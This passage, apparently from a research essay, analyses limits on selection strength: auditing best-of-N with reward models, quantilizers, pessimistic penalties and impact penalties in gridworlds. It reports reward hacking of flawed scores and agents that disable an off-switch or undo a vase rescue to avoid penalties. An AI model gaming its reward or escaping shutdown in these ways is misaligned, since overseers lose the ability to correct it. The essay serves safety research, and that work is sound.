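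The results are fairly reassuring about mild selection with the reward models tested, but the four language models in the public data all date from 2024, and every task had answers that a computer could check. With 32 responses per prompt, the data also can't show what happens in the top 1%.

### Auditing the top of the ranking

Anyone who can check true values for a sample of candidates can run a similar audit.

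1. Draw K candidates for each of several hundred prompts or problems. Score them all, and find the true value of each, for example by running tests on a program.
2. Rank the candidates for each prompt by score, and average the true values at each rank across prompts.
3. Compare the top eighth of the ranks with the average of all candidates. If the top eighth is worse, the score fails where selection uses it most.
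4. Estimate the value of best-of-N for every N up to K. Use half of the prompts to find the best N, and the other half to check that stopping there really helps.

The estimate in the last step is exact for the sampled candidates. If r(j) is the average value at rank j, counting from the lowest score, then

V_N = Σ r(j) × C(j − 1, N − 1) / C(K, N),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that the candidate at rank j is the best of N drawn from the K. With four candidates whose average values are 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.4 from the lowest rank to the highest, the value of best-of-N is 0.475 for N = 1, 0.517 for N = 2, 0.475 for N = 3 and 0.4 for N = 4. The best choice is N = 2, and taking the top scorer of all four is worse than choosing at random.

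To help identify the type of error, one can take the share of wrong answers that score above each score s and plot its logarithm against s. If the line keeps getting steeper, the errors are light-tailed and more selection should help. A constant slope means results will level off, and a line that flattens out suggests heavy tails.

Across the 65 combinations, the comparison in the third step predicted very well where a smaller N would help. Ordinary ranking accuracy predicted this about as well, because the reward models that failed on programming were poor at ranking programs in general, with accuracies between 39% and 54%. But the simulated failure occurred despite an accuracy of 83%, so checking ranking accuracy won't always be enough.

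No version of the audit covers an N larger than K. A defect that affects a share δ of candidates can change the value of best-of-N by at most Nδ times the range of possible values. If one candidate in 100,000 is worthless but gets a top score, best-of-32 loses at most 0.03% of that range, too little for any realistic audit to detect, but best-of-a-million would select a worthless candidate almost every time. Gui and colleagues prove that, whatever the results up to K, selecting by the score can lose its whole benefit at larger N.

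Maier and colleagues argue more broadly that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, because people can't state their values precisely enough to know how the errors are distributed. This claim is too strong for programs and other work that someone can check afterwards, at least within the range of the audit, but it holds beyond that range. To audit an Outcome Pump with a selection strength of ten million, someone would have to find the true value of tens of millions of unselected runs.

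## Limiting how strongly outcomes are selected

When an audit can't check outcomes ranked high enough, the alternative is to select less strongly. This doesn't require knowing where the score is wrong, because weak selection can't make any outcome much more likely than it was before.

### Quantilizers

In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, a rule for choosing actions that limits how strongly outcomes are selected. Taylor presented it at a conference in 2016. The rule has three steps.

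1. Start from a base distribution over actions, such as how often people would take each action in the same situation.
2. Rank the actions by expected utility, which is how well their results meet the stated goal on average.
3. Pick at random from the top fraction q, keeping the actions' relative odds. If the cut-off falls within one action's share, keep only the part of it that fits.

Suppose half of all people outside the burning building would call the fire brigade, one in a million would set off the gas main, and the rest would do nothing. If the goal is only to have the mother outside within 20 minutes, setting off the gas main works 90% of the time and calling the fire brigade works 50% of the time, so a maximizer always sets off the gas main. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 does so once in 10,000 times and otherwise calls the fire brigade.

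Selecting that strongly gains almost nothing here. With q = 0.5, the quantilizer calls almost as often and sets off the gas main only two times in a million.

To see why the danger is limited, write γ(a) for the base probability of action a and Q(a) for its probability under the quantilizer. The quantilizer drops some actions and multiplies the probability of the others by at most 1/q, so Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q for every action. Let c(a) be a cost that the ranking leaves out, which may be zero but not negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

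Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ γ(a) c(a).

The expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times its value under the base distribution. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, gives the limits as 10 times for q = 0.1 and 100 times for q = 0.01. If the cost is the probability of some harm, and that probability is 10⁻⁶ under the base distribution, it can rise to at most 10⁻⁴ when q = 0.01. It rises that far only if all the harm comes from actions in the top 1%.

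### Why no other rule has a better guarantee

Suppose we know that hidden costs average k under the base distribution γ, but not which actions have them. A rule chooses each action a with probability S(a). In the worst case, the whole cost belongs to the action whose probability the rule has raised by the largest factor, t. That action then costs k/γ(a), so the rule's expected cost is k × S(a)/γ(a), or kt. For a given k, the worst case depends only on t.

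Suppose a rule may make no action more than t times as likely as it is under the base distribution. The rule with the highest expected utility then raises the best action to t times its base probability, does the same for the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. This rule is a quantilizer with q = 1/t. Any rule with higher expected utility would have to exceed the limit t, which would weaken its guarantee.

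*When to use quantilization* (Carey, 2019) points out that a similar-looking rule lacks this protection. The rule subtracts a penalty for unusualness from each action's score, then always takes the one action with the highest result. If people take that action once in a million cases, its hidden cost can be a million times the average for the actions people take.

The guarantee also shows when stronger selection stops being worthwhile. Suppose usefulness is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the base distribution, and hidden harm averages 0.005 in the same units.

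| q | Average usefulness | Highest possible average cost | Guaranteed net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (copying people) | 0.50 | 0.005 | 0.495 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.5 | 0.495 |
| 0.001 | 0.9995 | 5 | −4.0 |

The best choice is q = 0.1. With q = 0.01, the guarantee is no better than for simply copying people.

Carey also describes two cases in which a quantilizer is the wrong choice. In the first, no action can have a hidden cost above some modest limit, and a maximizer may have the better guarantee. In the example, a limit of 0.05 would guarantee the maximizer 0.95. In the second, hidden effects can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad, and the only way to get any guarantee is to copy the base distribution. Hidden benefits among the low-ranked actions may balance hidden harms among the high-ranked ones, and a quantilizer would keep only the harms.

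### The limits for best-of-N

*Quantilization*, an overview on the forum LessWrong, calls the quantilizer more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. But anyone who can sample from the base distribution can easily build an approximate version, for example by drawing 1,000 candidates and picking one of the top ten at random. If a share p of candidates is harmful, the 1,000 draws contain 1,000p harmful ones on average. Even if all of these reach the top ten, the chance of picking a harmful one is at most 100p.

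For best-of-N the limit is Np. The selected candidate can be harmful only if at least one of the N draws is, and the probability of that is

1 − (1 − p)^N ≤ Np.

With p = 10⁻⁶ and N = 100, the limit is again 10⁻⁴. This argument doesn't involve the scores, so it holds for any rule that picks one of N independent draws.

At the same limit, a quantilizer selects slightly better candidates on average. With q = 0.01, its average choice is at the 99.5th percentile of the ranking, compared with about the 99th for best-of-100. Best-of-100 raises the probability of the very top candidates by the full factor of 100, but it sometimes selects candidates below the top 1%.

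The KL divergence of best-of-N from the base distribution follows from the density of the winner's rank u, N u^(N−1):

∫ N u^(N−1) ln(N u^(N−1)) du = ln N − (N − 1)/N.

For N = 100, this is about 3.6. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is an upper bound when the possible outputs are finite in number and have different scores. It is exact if the scores vary continuously and no single output has positive probability. Researchers had often treated it as always exact.

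The formula can be far too high when there are only a few possible outputs. If the output is a fair coin flip and heads scores higher than tails, best-of-100 produces heads practically every time. The divergence is then about ln 2, or 0.69, and it can't exceed ln 2 however large N becomes, while the formula grows without limit. If no output has a probability above δ, the formula's error is at most 2N(N − 1)δ. For long texts, where no output is typically more likely than one in a billion, the error with N = 100 is at most about 0.00002.

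Increasing N from 100 to 1,000,000 raises the divergence only from 3.6 to 12.8, but it can make a rare harm 10,000 times more likely.

### Relying on the base distribution

Each of these limits allows harm at some multiple of its base rate. If people cause some harm in 1% of cases, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could cause it every time. *Embedded Agency* asks where a trustworthy base distribution would come from and how to estimate its average error.

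Carey's partial answer is that designers may forget rare failures when they write down a goal, but they shouldn't forget mistakes they often make themselves. They can include the common mistakes in the ranking and rely on the limit for the rare ones. This works only for mistakes that people notice. It doesn't help with harms that people often cause without realizing it, which a base distribution taken from human behaviour would also include.

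The limit also applies to good actions. With q = 0.01, an idea that would occur to one researcher in a billion comes up at most once in ten million times, and an idea that would occur to nobody never comes up. Raising the rare idea's probability to even 10% would require q to be at most 10⁻⁸, which would allow rare harms to become 100 million times as likely.

This objection has no complete answer, because the quantilizer's safety comes from staying close to what people do. MIRI describes the quantilizer as a compromise between a human and a maximizer. It also mentions a variant of Taylor's that limits impact only within a specified domain, which leaves more freedom elsewhere. Carey thinks the method suits tasks where beating a human demonstrator by a small factor is enough, and considers it an open question whether any important tasks are like that.

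### Repeated choices

A quantilizer that makes ten choices in a row, each from the top 10%, can make a particular sequence of actions 10¹⁰ times as likely as it is when people choose. Suppose a disaster requires ten unusual steps, each of which people take 5% of the time. People complete the sequence about once in ten trillion attempts. If every step ranks in the top 10%, the quantilizer takes each one half the time and completes the sequence about once in a thousand attempts.

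The multiplier is this large only when the harm depends on the whole sequence of choices. If any one of the ten choices can cause the harm on its own, with a chance that doesn't depend on the other choices, then each chance rises at most tenfold, and so does their sum. A long task is therefore most dangerous when steps that look harmless combine to cause harm.

Applying the rule to whole plans solves the problem. If the quantilizer ranks complete ten-step plans and draws one from the top 10%, no plan can become more than ten times as likely. However, this makes selection at each step much weaker. Ten separate choices with the same overall limit would each have to come from the top 79%.

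A plan also has to say what to do in every situation that might arise, so there can be far too many plans to list. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* gives an algorithm that handles this for Markov decision processes, a standard model in which each action leads to the next situation with known probabilities. The algorithm's running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, so quantilizing is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization.

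The same compounding can occur with language models. Beirami and colleagues discuss a method that applies best-of-N to successive blocks of a text, which generally achieves similar results with an N one tenth as large. If a text has ten blocks and each is the best of four, the developers generate only 40 blocks, but a particular text can become up to 4¹⁰ (about a million) times as likely. A developer who judged by the number of blocks generated would greatly underestimate how strongly the method can select.

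The proof also assumes that an action does the same amount of harm whoever takes it and however often it is taken. One trader who sells a stock at noon does little harm. If thousands of quantilizers all calculate that noon is a good time to sell, they may cause a crash that no one could have predicted from the records of individual traders.

### Building other agents

A quantilizer might also build a maximizer. *Embedded Agency* notes that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve its way of choosing when it improves itself or builds another agent. MIRI replies that a maximizer might be good at reaching the goal, but handing the task to one may be a bizarre action under the base distribution, so a quantilizer would rarely do it.

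The reply depends on how common such delegation is. If one programmer in a thousand would solve the task by writing an unrestricted optimizer, a quantilizer with q = 0.001 could do so every time. In principle the guarantee covers this case, because the harm from an action includes everything that follows from it, including what the new program does later. But that harm has to be estimated, and records of programmers building weak optimizers are poor evidence of how much harm a strong one would do.

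### Setting q without knowing what is valuable

Stuart Armstrong argues in *"How conservative" should the partial maximisers be?* that there is no principled way to choose q. He imagines two graphs of true value against q. In one, value collapses if q falls just below its best setting. In the other, value barely changes across large values of q and improves only when q is small enough to be disastrous in the first case. Either graph could be right, and nobody can draw the correct graph without a full definition of what is valuable.

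Armstrong raises a similar problem for rules that are cautious by design. Suppose an AI system finds an unexpected red button connected to nuclear weapons. Whether pressing it is cautious depends on whether it launches the weapons or cancels a launch.

A commenter suggested that any critical value of q should show up as a large gap in the scores used to rank the actions. That would work only if the scores tracked the actions' true value, but the collapse happens because the scores don't track it.

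Armstrong is right that we can't know the best q without more information, but someone can choose a safe q without knowing either graph if they have a reliable upper limit on the base rate of a harm and know what rate they could tolerate. In the second world, a quantilizer with that q would be safe but of little use.

### Penalties and pessimism

The newer rules come mostly from work on choosing among a language model's answers. One group of these rules penalizes departures from the model's ordinary behaviour. The theorem about heavy-tailed errors showed that a KL penalty can fail to stop rare, hugely overrated answers. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a chi-squared penalty, the same measure that limited rare actions in success conditioning.

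Let scores run from 0 to R, and let β be the strength of the penalty. The KL penalty multiplies an answer's probability by a factor proportional to e^(score/β). The chi-squared penalty multiplies it by

(score − λ)/β,

or by zero if the score is below λ, where λ is the cut-off that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The first factor can be as large as e^(R/β), while the second can't exceed 1 + R/β.

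Suppose one answer in a million wrongly gets a perfect score of 1, every other answer gets 0, and β = 0.1. The overrated answer's probability can rise to about 2% under the KL penalty, but only to 11 in a million under the chi-squared penalty.

Huang and colleagues' method, InferenceTimePessimism, draws N answers, estimates λ from their scores, and then goes through a set of draws, accepting each answer with a probability proportional to its factor. Choosing β well requires knowing ε², the score's average squared error over the model's ordinary answers, and the coverage coefficient C, which measures how far an ideal way of answering departs from the model's usual one. If the ideal is to choose evenly from the best 1% of answers, C is 100. The recommended β is about ε/√C, so a typical error of 0.1 would then give a β of 0.01.

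Best-of-N has only one setting, N, which must be large enough to find a good answer but small enough to limit the error in the answer selected. That error can average as much as √N × ε, where ε is the typical error. If ε is 0.05 and N is 100, that is 0.5, half of a scale from 0 to 1. Huang and colleagues prove that, ignoring constants and logarithms, best-of-N can fall short of the ideal by as much as ε^(2/3) even at the best N, while their method can reduce the shortfall to about ε. When answers are either right or wrong, best-of-N with a well-chosen N can do about as well as their method.

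They tested both methods with the language model Phi-3-Mini and four reward models, taking up to 8,192 draws per question. The table shows the change in accuracy, in per cent, compared with the model's ordinary answers. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and the MMLU questions cover mathematics and chemistry.

| Reward model | GSM8K, best-of-N | GSM8K, pessimism | MMLU, best-of-N | MMLU, pessimism |
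|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | −5.6 | 0.9 | −5.6 | −0.7 |
| Gemma-RM | 4.1 | 5.6 | 7.6 | 14.3 |
| Llama-RM | 12.1 | 12.0 | 25.4 | 24.5 |
| Armo-RM | 13.1 | 12.4 | 16.2 | 21.1 |

With OASST, the smallest reward model, best-of-N did worse than not selecting at all, and pessimism prevented most or all of the loss. Many of the other differences were not statistically significant. The comparison also favours pessimism, because it uses the best β found but keeps N at 8,192 for best-of-N.

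### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

Yu, Wu and Block (2026) object in *From Curiosity to Caution* that InferenceTimePessimism is too conservative because it treats all unusual answers alike. Their method, caution, estimates how unfamiliar each answer is to the reward model. They train a small network on ordinary answers to predict the reward model's internal representation of each one. The network predicts poorly for answers unlike those it was trained on, so they subtract a multiple of its prediction error from each answer's score and choose the answer with the highest result. This requires access to the reward model's internals and a supply of typical questions, but no correct answers.

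They tested it on answers from a small Llama model, with OASST as the reward model. The network was trained only on GSM8K, so the other two benchmarks test whether it can still detect unfamiliar answers on other tasks. MATH-500 has harder mathematics problems, and BIG-Bench Hard is a mixed set of reasoning tasks. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at the best N and at N = 512.

| What the selection uses | GSM8K, best N | GSM8K, N = 512 | MATH-500, best N | MATH-500, N = 512 | BIG-Bench Hard, best N | BIG-Bench Hard, N = 512 |
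|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 79.3 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Score and familiarity | 82.6 | 81.1 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |
| Familiarity only | 81.3 | 80.3 | 13.6 | 11.9 | 22.9 | 22.1 |

Caution removed most of the decline on GSM8K. On the other two benchmarks, ignoring the reward model and picking the most familiar answer worked best, so part of the gain probably comes from relying less on a bad score. In a separate test on GSM8K, a penalty weight of 0.2 gave 72.5% at N = 512, hardly better than no penalty, while a weight of 0.8 gave 81.0%.

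Unfamiliarity is an imperfect sign of harm, so Caution may reject an original proof and accept a common piece of dangerous advice. It still returns one of N draws, so the N-fold limit on harm applies, but it adds no further guarantee.

### Tuning and tail estimates

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes Best-of-Poisson, a rule that makes the number of draws random. It draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and takes the best of that many answers. If the scores are evenly spread between 0 and 1, the result is almost the same as with an ideal KL penalty, with a KL divergence at most 0.007 higher at the same average score. Computing the ideal directly would require summing over every possible text.

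Assuming that scores are evenly spread is mild, because anyone can replace scores with ranks. Ranking also removes much of the danger of relying on a KL penalty, since an extremely high score then counts only as the top rank. Best-of-Poisson takes μ + 1 draws on average, so it can multiply the probability of a harmful outcome by at most μ + 1.

It doesn't show which μ to use. Khalaf and colleagues propose HedgeTune for choosing it, which needs a sample of answers with both their scores and their true values. HedgeTune searches for the selection strength at which true value peaks, and it can also set N for best-of-N. They support this with a theorem that true value either keeps moving in one direction as selection gets stronger or reverses direction exactly once.

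The theorem is too general as stated. Suppose the lowest-ranked 50% of answers are wrong, the next 49% are right, the next 0.99% are wrong and the top 0.01% are right. Best-of-N then picks a right answer about 49% of the time for N = 1, 90% for N = 10, 10% for N = 1,000 and almost always for N = 100,000. The conclusion holds if average true value changes direction at most once along the ranking, as Gui and colleagues prove for best-of-N. Anyone using HedgeTune therefore has reason to check whether it changes direction more than once.

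*Best-of-Tails* (2026) adjusts the degree of caution separately for each prompt, without using any true values. It converts each score r between 0 and 1 into 1/(1 − r), so that scores close to the maximum become very large numbers. It then estimates how heavy the upper tail of these numbers is with the Hill estimator, which divides each of the top few numbers by the largest number below them and averages the logarithms of the results. If the top scores are 0.99, 0.98 and 0.96 and the next is 0.92, the converted numbers are 100, 50, 25 and 12.5, and the estimate is (ln 8 + ln 4 + ln 2)/3, or about 1.4.

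However, you can't infer the tail of the errors from the tail of the scores. Many very high scores could mean that the prompt is easy and the answers are excellent, or that the reward model has a flaw that many answers exploit. Telling these apart requires knowing the answers' true values.

The table compares the rules. The last column gives the largest factor by which each rule can raise the probability of a harm in a single selection.

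| Rule | Information needed to set it | Largest factor |
|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer | Base rate of the harm | 1/q |
| Best-of-N | Base rate of the harm | N |
| KL penalty on raw scores | A suitable β | e^(R/β) |
| InferenceTimePessimism, computed exactly | Average squared error and coverage | 1 + R/β |
| Caution | Typical answers and the reward model's internals | N |
| Best-of-Poisson with HedgeTune | True values for a sample | μ + 1 |
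| *Best-of-Tails* | Scores of the N candidates | N |

The lower five rules are meant to get more value out of selection, but guaranteeing that a harm stays rare still requires knowing its base rate.

### Choosing q or N from a tolerable harm rate

Let p be an upper limit on the base rate of a harm, and r the highest rate that someone will tolerate. The limits then require

q ≥ p/r and N ≤ r/p.

Suppose a company wants a language model to answer customers' questions about medicines and will accept at most one dangerous answer in 10,000. Pharmacists check 300,000 unselected answers and find none dangerous. The company can then be 95% confident that the base rate is below 1 in 100,000, so it can use best-of-10 or a quantilizer with q = 0.1, either of which raises that rate at most tenfold.

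If the pharmacists had found three dangerous answers, the upper limit would be about 2.6 in 100,000. N could then be at most 3, and q at least 0.26. Three cases are too few to estimate the rate precisely, so the company shouldn't use the observed rate of 1 in 100,000, which would again allow N = 10.

The company also has to count how many selections go into each answer. If it built each answer from two blocks and chose each block from three drafts, the increases could multiply, making dangerous answers up to nine times as likely, close to the tenfold limit. A rate that is tolerable for one reply may also not be tolerable over a year. With a million replies a year, a rate of one in 10,000 means up to 100 dangerous answers. To expect at most one a year with best-of-10, the company would need a base rate below one in ten million, and to show this it would have to check 30 million answers without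 finding a dangerous one.

*Embedded Agency* uses the same division for errors in the score. Suppose the score overestimates ordinary answers by at most 0.002 on average, counting underestimates as zero. If the company can accept an average overestimate of 0.05, it can select from the top 0.002/0.05, or 4%, of answers. The company has to satisfy both limits, and in this example the limit on dangerous answers is stricter.

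These limits assume that every dangerous answer gets a top score. If the pharmacists know where dangerous answers rank, they can estimate the actual effect. Best-of-10 multiplies the probability of an answer at rank u by 10u⁹, which makes an answer at the 90th percentile about four times as likely and one at the median about a fiftieth as likely. The company could then justify a larger N for the dangers it has seen, but not for those that have never turned up in its checks. If best-of-10 isn't good enough, the company can also make dangerous answers rarer before selecting, since halving their base rate allows N to double.

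## Changing what is selected for

Selecting less strongly leaves the target unchanged. Someone who can change the target could, for example, rule out particular paths, accept more ordinary ones, penalize side effects, or judge each step before anyone knows its result.

### Patching the wish

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, the mother falls from a window when explosions are forbidden. Yudkowsky then adds clauses to the wish, each of which rules out only one path. The longer wish is for her to be outside, but not because the building exploded, not because its walls crumbled so that it no longer has boundaries, and not because a rescue worker carried out her body after the fire.

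Yudkowsky argues that the list has no natural end. People reject a plan to blow up a building with their mother inside because they foresee that she would die, not because they carry around a rule against it. Each patch records the judgement on only one path, so a complete list would need a judgement on every path. Writing down the values behind those judgements doesn't make the wish short either. The user cares whether the mother lives, how badly she is burned and whether the rescue traumatizes her. They would accept the family dog's death if saving her required it, but would rather avoid it, so a flat ban on paths that kill the dog would discard some good rescues. Yudkowsky grants that all these judgements have a finite description, but denies that it is short.

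One reader of the essay replied that a pump might be worth using even if its user could remove only some of the bad outcomes. The ceiling on harm suggests when this is right. The list has to be long enough that

P(all unlisted harms) ≤ tolerable rate × P(target after exclusions).

Suppose the most common kind of accident at fires has a probability of 1 in 1,000, and the k-th most common is k² times rarer. After the user excludes the n most common kinds, the remaining kinds have a total probability of about 1 in 1,000n. If the user tolerates harm in one of every 10,000 kept runs, about 30 exclusions are enough for a target with a base probability of 0.35. A target with a base probability of one in ten million would require at least 100 million exclusions to meet the same limit. A short list of exclusions can therefore work when the target is fairly likely to begin with, but Yudkowsky is right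 that patching is hopeless when it is very unlikely.

A patch that requires the mother to be alive and unhurt an hour later excludes the explosion, the fall and any other path that injures her, including those nobody thought of. It doesn't exclude harm to other people, or injuries that the pump's scanners can't detect.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves a related result about planners. The agent in the paper maximizes an objective that scores only outcomes and imperfectly represents what its designer wants. The paper measures how many bits of information the objective carries about the designer's true preferences. The designer has to supply a message at least that long. Under the paper's conditions, a safe objective for a very capable agent takes an impractically long message, even though random or simple behaviour is safe. For example,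 a robot controlled by an untrained network falls over, while a superintelligent robot maximizing a random objective might rearrange the whole world.

Marklund and colleagues also prove that limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces valuable results, much as weak selection does. The proof assumes that competent pursuit of an arbitrary objective usually ends badly, so it won't persuade anyone who doubts that.

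Developers usually patch failures as they appear. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) notes that this requires somebody to notice the bad behaviour, find a fix that doesn't break the system, and be able to switch the system off and replace it, all before it does serious damage. The user of an Outcome Pump can't work this way, because they experience only one run, the final one.

### The Regret Button

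With the Regret Button, the user doesn't have to foresee any particular harm. But the button adds "button not pressed" to the target, and a run can meet that condition either because all is well or because the user is unable to press it.

Let h be the share of target-reaching runs that are harmful, and u the share of those harmful runs in which the user can't press. If the user presses in all the other harmful runs and never without cause, and every press leads to a reset, the harmful share of the kept runs is

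hu / (hu + 1 − h).

The table uses u = 1%.

| | Harm is rare on the target | Harm is usual on the target |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful runs without the button | 1% | 99.9% |
| Harmful runs with the button | 0.01% | 91% |
| Runs with a user who can't press, without the button | 0.01% | 1% |
| Runs with a user who can't press, with the button | 0.01% | 91% |
| Increase in selection strength | 1% | 91-fold |

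The button divides the odds of harm by 100 in both columns. That is enough when the odds start at 1 to 99, but when they start at 999 to 1, harm is still ten times as likely as a good result. Reducing harm to 1% in that column would require the user to be able to press the button in all but about one in 100,000 harmful runs.

In both columns, the only harms that remain are those the user could not stop. When harm is usual, the button also endangers the user, who has a 91% chance of being unable to press it but would probably have watched the disaster unhurt if there were no button.

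A confirmation button would work better. If the pump keeps a run only when the user confirms an hour later that all is well, an unconscious user no longer counts as satisfied. But neither button helps against harm the user doesn't notice, such as lung damage that appears the next day.

### Widening the target

In the burning building, a longer deadline made the explosion rare because ordinary rescues could then meet the target. Widening a target helps only if it makes ordinary methods like these sufficient. Lowering the distance from 100 metres to 50 while keeping the five-second deadline would do almost nothing, since nobody can carry a person 50 metres in five seconds either.

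To keep a harm with base probability p at or below a tolerable rate r, the target needs a base probability of at least p/r. If explosions occur in one run in a million and the user tolerates one in 10,000, the target must occur in at least 1% of runs. Suppose the mother gets out within ten minutes in 10% of runs, within five minutes in 1%, and within two minutes in 0.01%. Five minutes is the shortest of these deadlines that meets the 1% minimum.

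A target can also be too wide. With a deadline of a full day, practically every run meets the target, because somebody eventually carries the mother's body out. If she gets out alive in 35% of runs, the pump also keeps the other 65%, in which she dies. Requiring that she be alive solves this, and the selection strength is still only about 2.9.

With a graded target, the equivalent remedy is to cap the score. When the weight grew tenfold with every ten metres, explosions outnumbered rescues almost 30 to 1. If the weight instead stops growing at 30 metres, where a rescue leaves the mother safe, explosions make up about three in a million of the successful runs.

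### Penalizing side effects

An impact penalty charges for changes in general, so nobody has to list the bad ones. Researchers developed such penalties for agents that learn from rewards. At every step, the agent receives

task reward − β × deviation from a baseline state,

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, explain the idea with a vase and an omelette. An agent crossing a room should walk around the vase, because breaking it saves only a little time. An agent making an omelette should still break the eggs, because the reward outweighs the penalty.

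Their measure of deviation depends on which states the agent can still reach. Write R(x; y) for the reachability of state y from state x, which is the average of γ^N if the agent takes the best route and needs N steps. With γ below 1, slower routes count for less, and with γ = 1 only the chance of ever arriving matters. If s is the current state and s′ the baseline state, relative reachability is

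d(s; s′) = (1/number of states) × Σ max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0),

where the sum runs over all states y. It is the average loss of reachability compared with the baseline.

Suppose a room contains 100 vases that an agent can break but not mend. With γ = 1, relative reachability gives a penalty of 0.5 for breaking one vase, because half of all states become unreachable. The penalty is 0.75 for breaking two vases and 0.999 for breaking ten. A simpler measure, based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline state, gives the maximum penalty of 1 for breaking any number of vases. Relative reachability is an improvement, but after ten vases are broken, breaking the other ninety adds almost nothing to the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to states that people value, which might reduce this problem.

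Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, consider goals instead of states. Their method, attainable utility preservation, uses a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. Let Q_i(s, a) be the most future reward the agent could expect under auxiliary function i after taking action a in state s, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. The penalty is

penalty(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|,

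and the agent receives

R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / Σ Q_i(s, ∅),

where R is the task reward and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The reasoning is that an action that greatly changes the agent's ability to pursue many arbitrary goals probably also affects the goal its designers should have given it.

### Choosing the baseline

A poor baseline can cause side effects of its own. Krakovna and colleagues tested several baselines in gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of squares. In one, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. Agents that compared the world with its starting state took the sushi off the belt so that nobody could eat it.

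In another gridworld, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent never acted, the vase is broken in the baseline, so the agent is penalized as long as the vase stays intact. Under several versions of the penalty, the agent rescued the vase, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt. An agent that rescued the mother from a fire might likewise send her back inside.

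Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment avoids both problems. Turner and colleagues used this stepwise baseline in five gridworlds. Relative reachability was at a disadvantage in their comparison because it used the never-acted baseline.

| Gridworld | Behaviour to avoid | Attainable utility | Relative reachability | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options | Pushing a crate into a corner | Avoided | Avoided | Not avoided |
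| Damage | Bumping into a person | Avoided | Avoided | Not avoided |
| Correction | Disabling the off-switch | Avoided | Not avoided | Not avoided |
| Offset | Rescuing a vase and putting it back | Avoided | Not avoided | Avoided |
| Interference | Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | Avoided | Avoided | Avoided |

Both penalties kept the crate out of the corner and the agent away from the person. They differed on the off-switch because relative reachability penalizes only lost abilities, and an agent that stays switched on loses none. Attainable utility preservation also penalizes gains, so escaping shutdown carries a large penalty. However, Krakovna and colleagues note that penalizing gains also discourages desirable changes.

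The penalty can also fail when effects are delayed. In Correction, the agent has two steps in which to disable the switch. Suppose the only auxiliary function gives a reward of 1 for each step the agent stays on, with future rewards discounted by 0.996 per step. Disabling the switch at once is worth 250. Waiting is worth 249, because the agent can still disable the switch on the next step, so the penalty is only 1. The successful version instead compared disabling the switch with waiting on the assumption that the agent did nothing afterwards, which makes the penalty close to 250.

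Doing nothing isn't always a safe baseline either. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of driving a car on a winding road, where doing nothing leads to a crash. The agent is not penalized for spilling coffee in the car, because the spill is compared with a crash.

### Larger tests and recent work

Wainwright and Eckersley's *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder test based on the Game of Life, in which simple rules make patterns of cells grow and die. The agent earns rewards for building or removing some patterns, and its side effects are the damage it does to other patterns. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested attainable utility preservation in SafeLife, using a single auxiliary function that a neural network derived from random exploration. The table compares this method with the same training without a penalty.

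| Task | Side effects | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Building patterns | 28% as many | Higher |
| Removing patterns | About 75% as many | About the same |
| Building among more fragile patterns | 63% as many | Lower |
| Building while other cells appear at random | 39% as many | 11% higher |

A cruder penalty on every change from the starting state led to fewer side effects in two of these tasks. But the agent earned less reward, and usually earned none when cells appeared at random. The researchers were surprised that using four or eight auxiliary functions worked worse than using one. When they made the penalty too strong, the agent stopped moving.

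These are still small worlds that a computer can simulate. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) argues that impact measures are hard to apply to advanced agents because the measures require observing the state of the environment. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that attainable utility preservation protects the agent's own options. An agent whose auxiliary goals have nothing to do with the mother could therefore avoid destroying the building, because that would limit its options, but still let her fall from the window.

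*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) keeps the stepwise baseline but penalizes only negative effects, which it estimates from imagined situations. Agents in Correction were free to disable the off-switch because they were penalized only for losses.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt the penalty to language models. They replace the Q-values with scores from several overseers, such as smaller language models, and add up how far each action's scores differ from those of a cautious fallback action. They also adjust λ after every action:

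new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α),

where the loss measures the harm just done, from 0 to 1, α is the tolerable average loss and η is the size of the adjustment. Adding up these changes over n actions gives

average loss = α + (final λ − initial λ) / (ηn).

Once λ is large enough, the agent always chooses the fallback, which by assumption does no harm. This stops λ from rising forever, so the average loss ends up at α or below.

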